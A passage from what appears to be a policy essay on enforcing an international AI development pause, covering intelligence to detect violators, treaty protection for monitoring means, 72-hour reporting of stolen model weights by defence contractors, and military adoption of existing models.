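Extra money for intelligence on foreign AI would shorten the time it takes to detect cheating and so reduce a violator's head start. This would require no exception to the pause. A rival would dislike the additional spying but expect it, and the parties could make some of it legitimate. Several nuclear treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and a moratorium could include a similar rule.

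Agencies would also need to know quickly if someone had stolen a model from their suppliers. A proposal summarized by Sen. Gillibrand's office would require the military's frontier AI contractors to report security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours. The Pentagon would have seven days to tell Congress.

Faster adoption of existing models is the only hedge that would make the armed forces stronger during the pause. Some legislators who want limits on military AI also support it. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a bill summary from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, combines such limits with a call to field AI "at speed and at scale". It also calls for "verified and validated" systems, which would be easier to deliver during a pause.

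The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared in 1963 that the test ban would create a "euphoria" in the West and weaken support for military spending. A visible programme to install and improve existing models would address a similar fear about an AI pause. Reassuring the rival would be harder, because it would see American forces using AI for more tasks and could not easily tell whether scaffolding around existing models or a secret new model was responsible.
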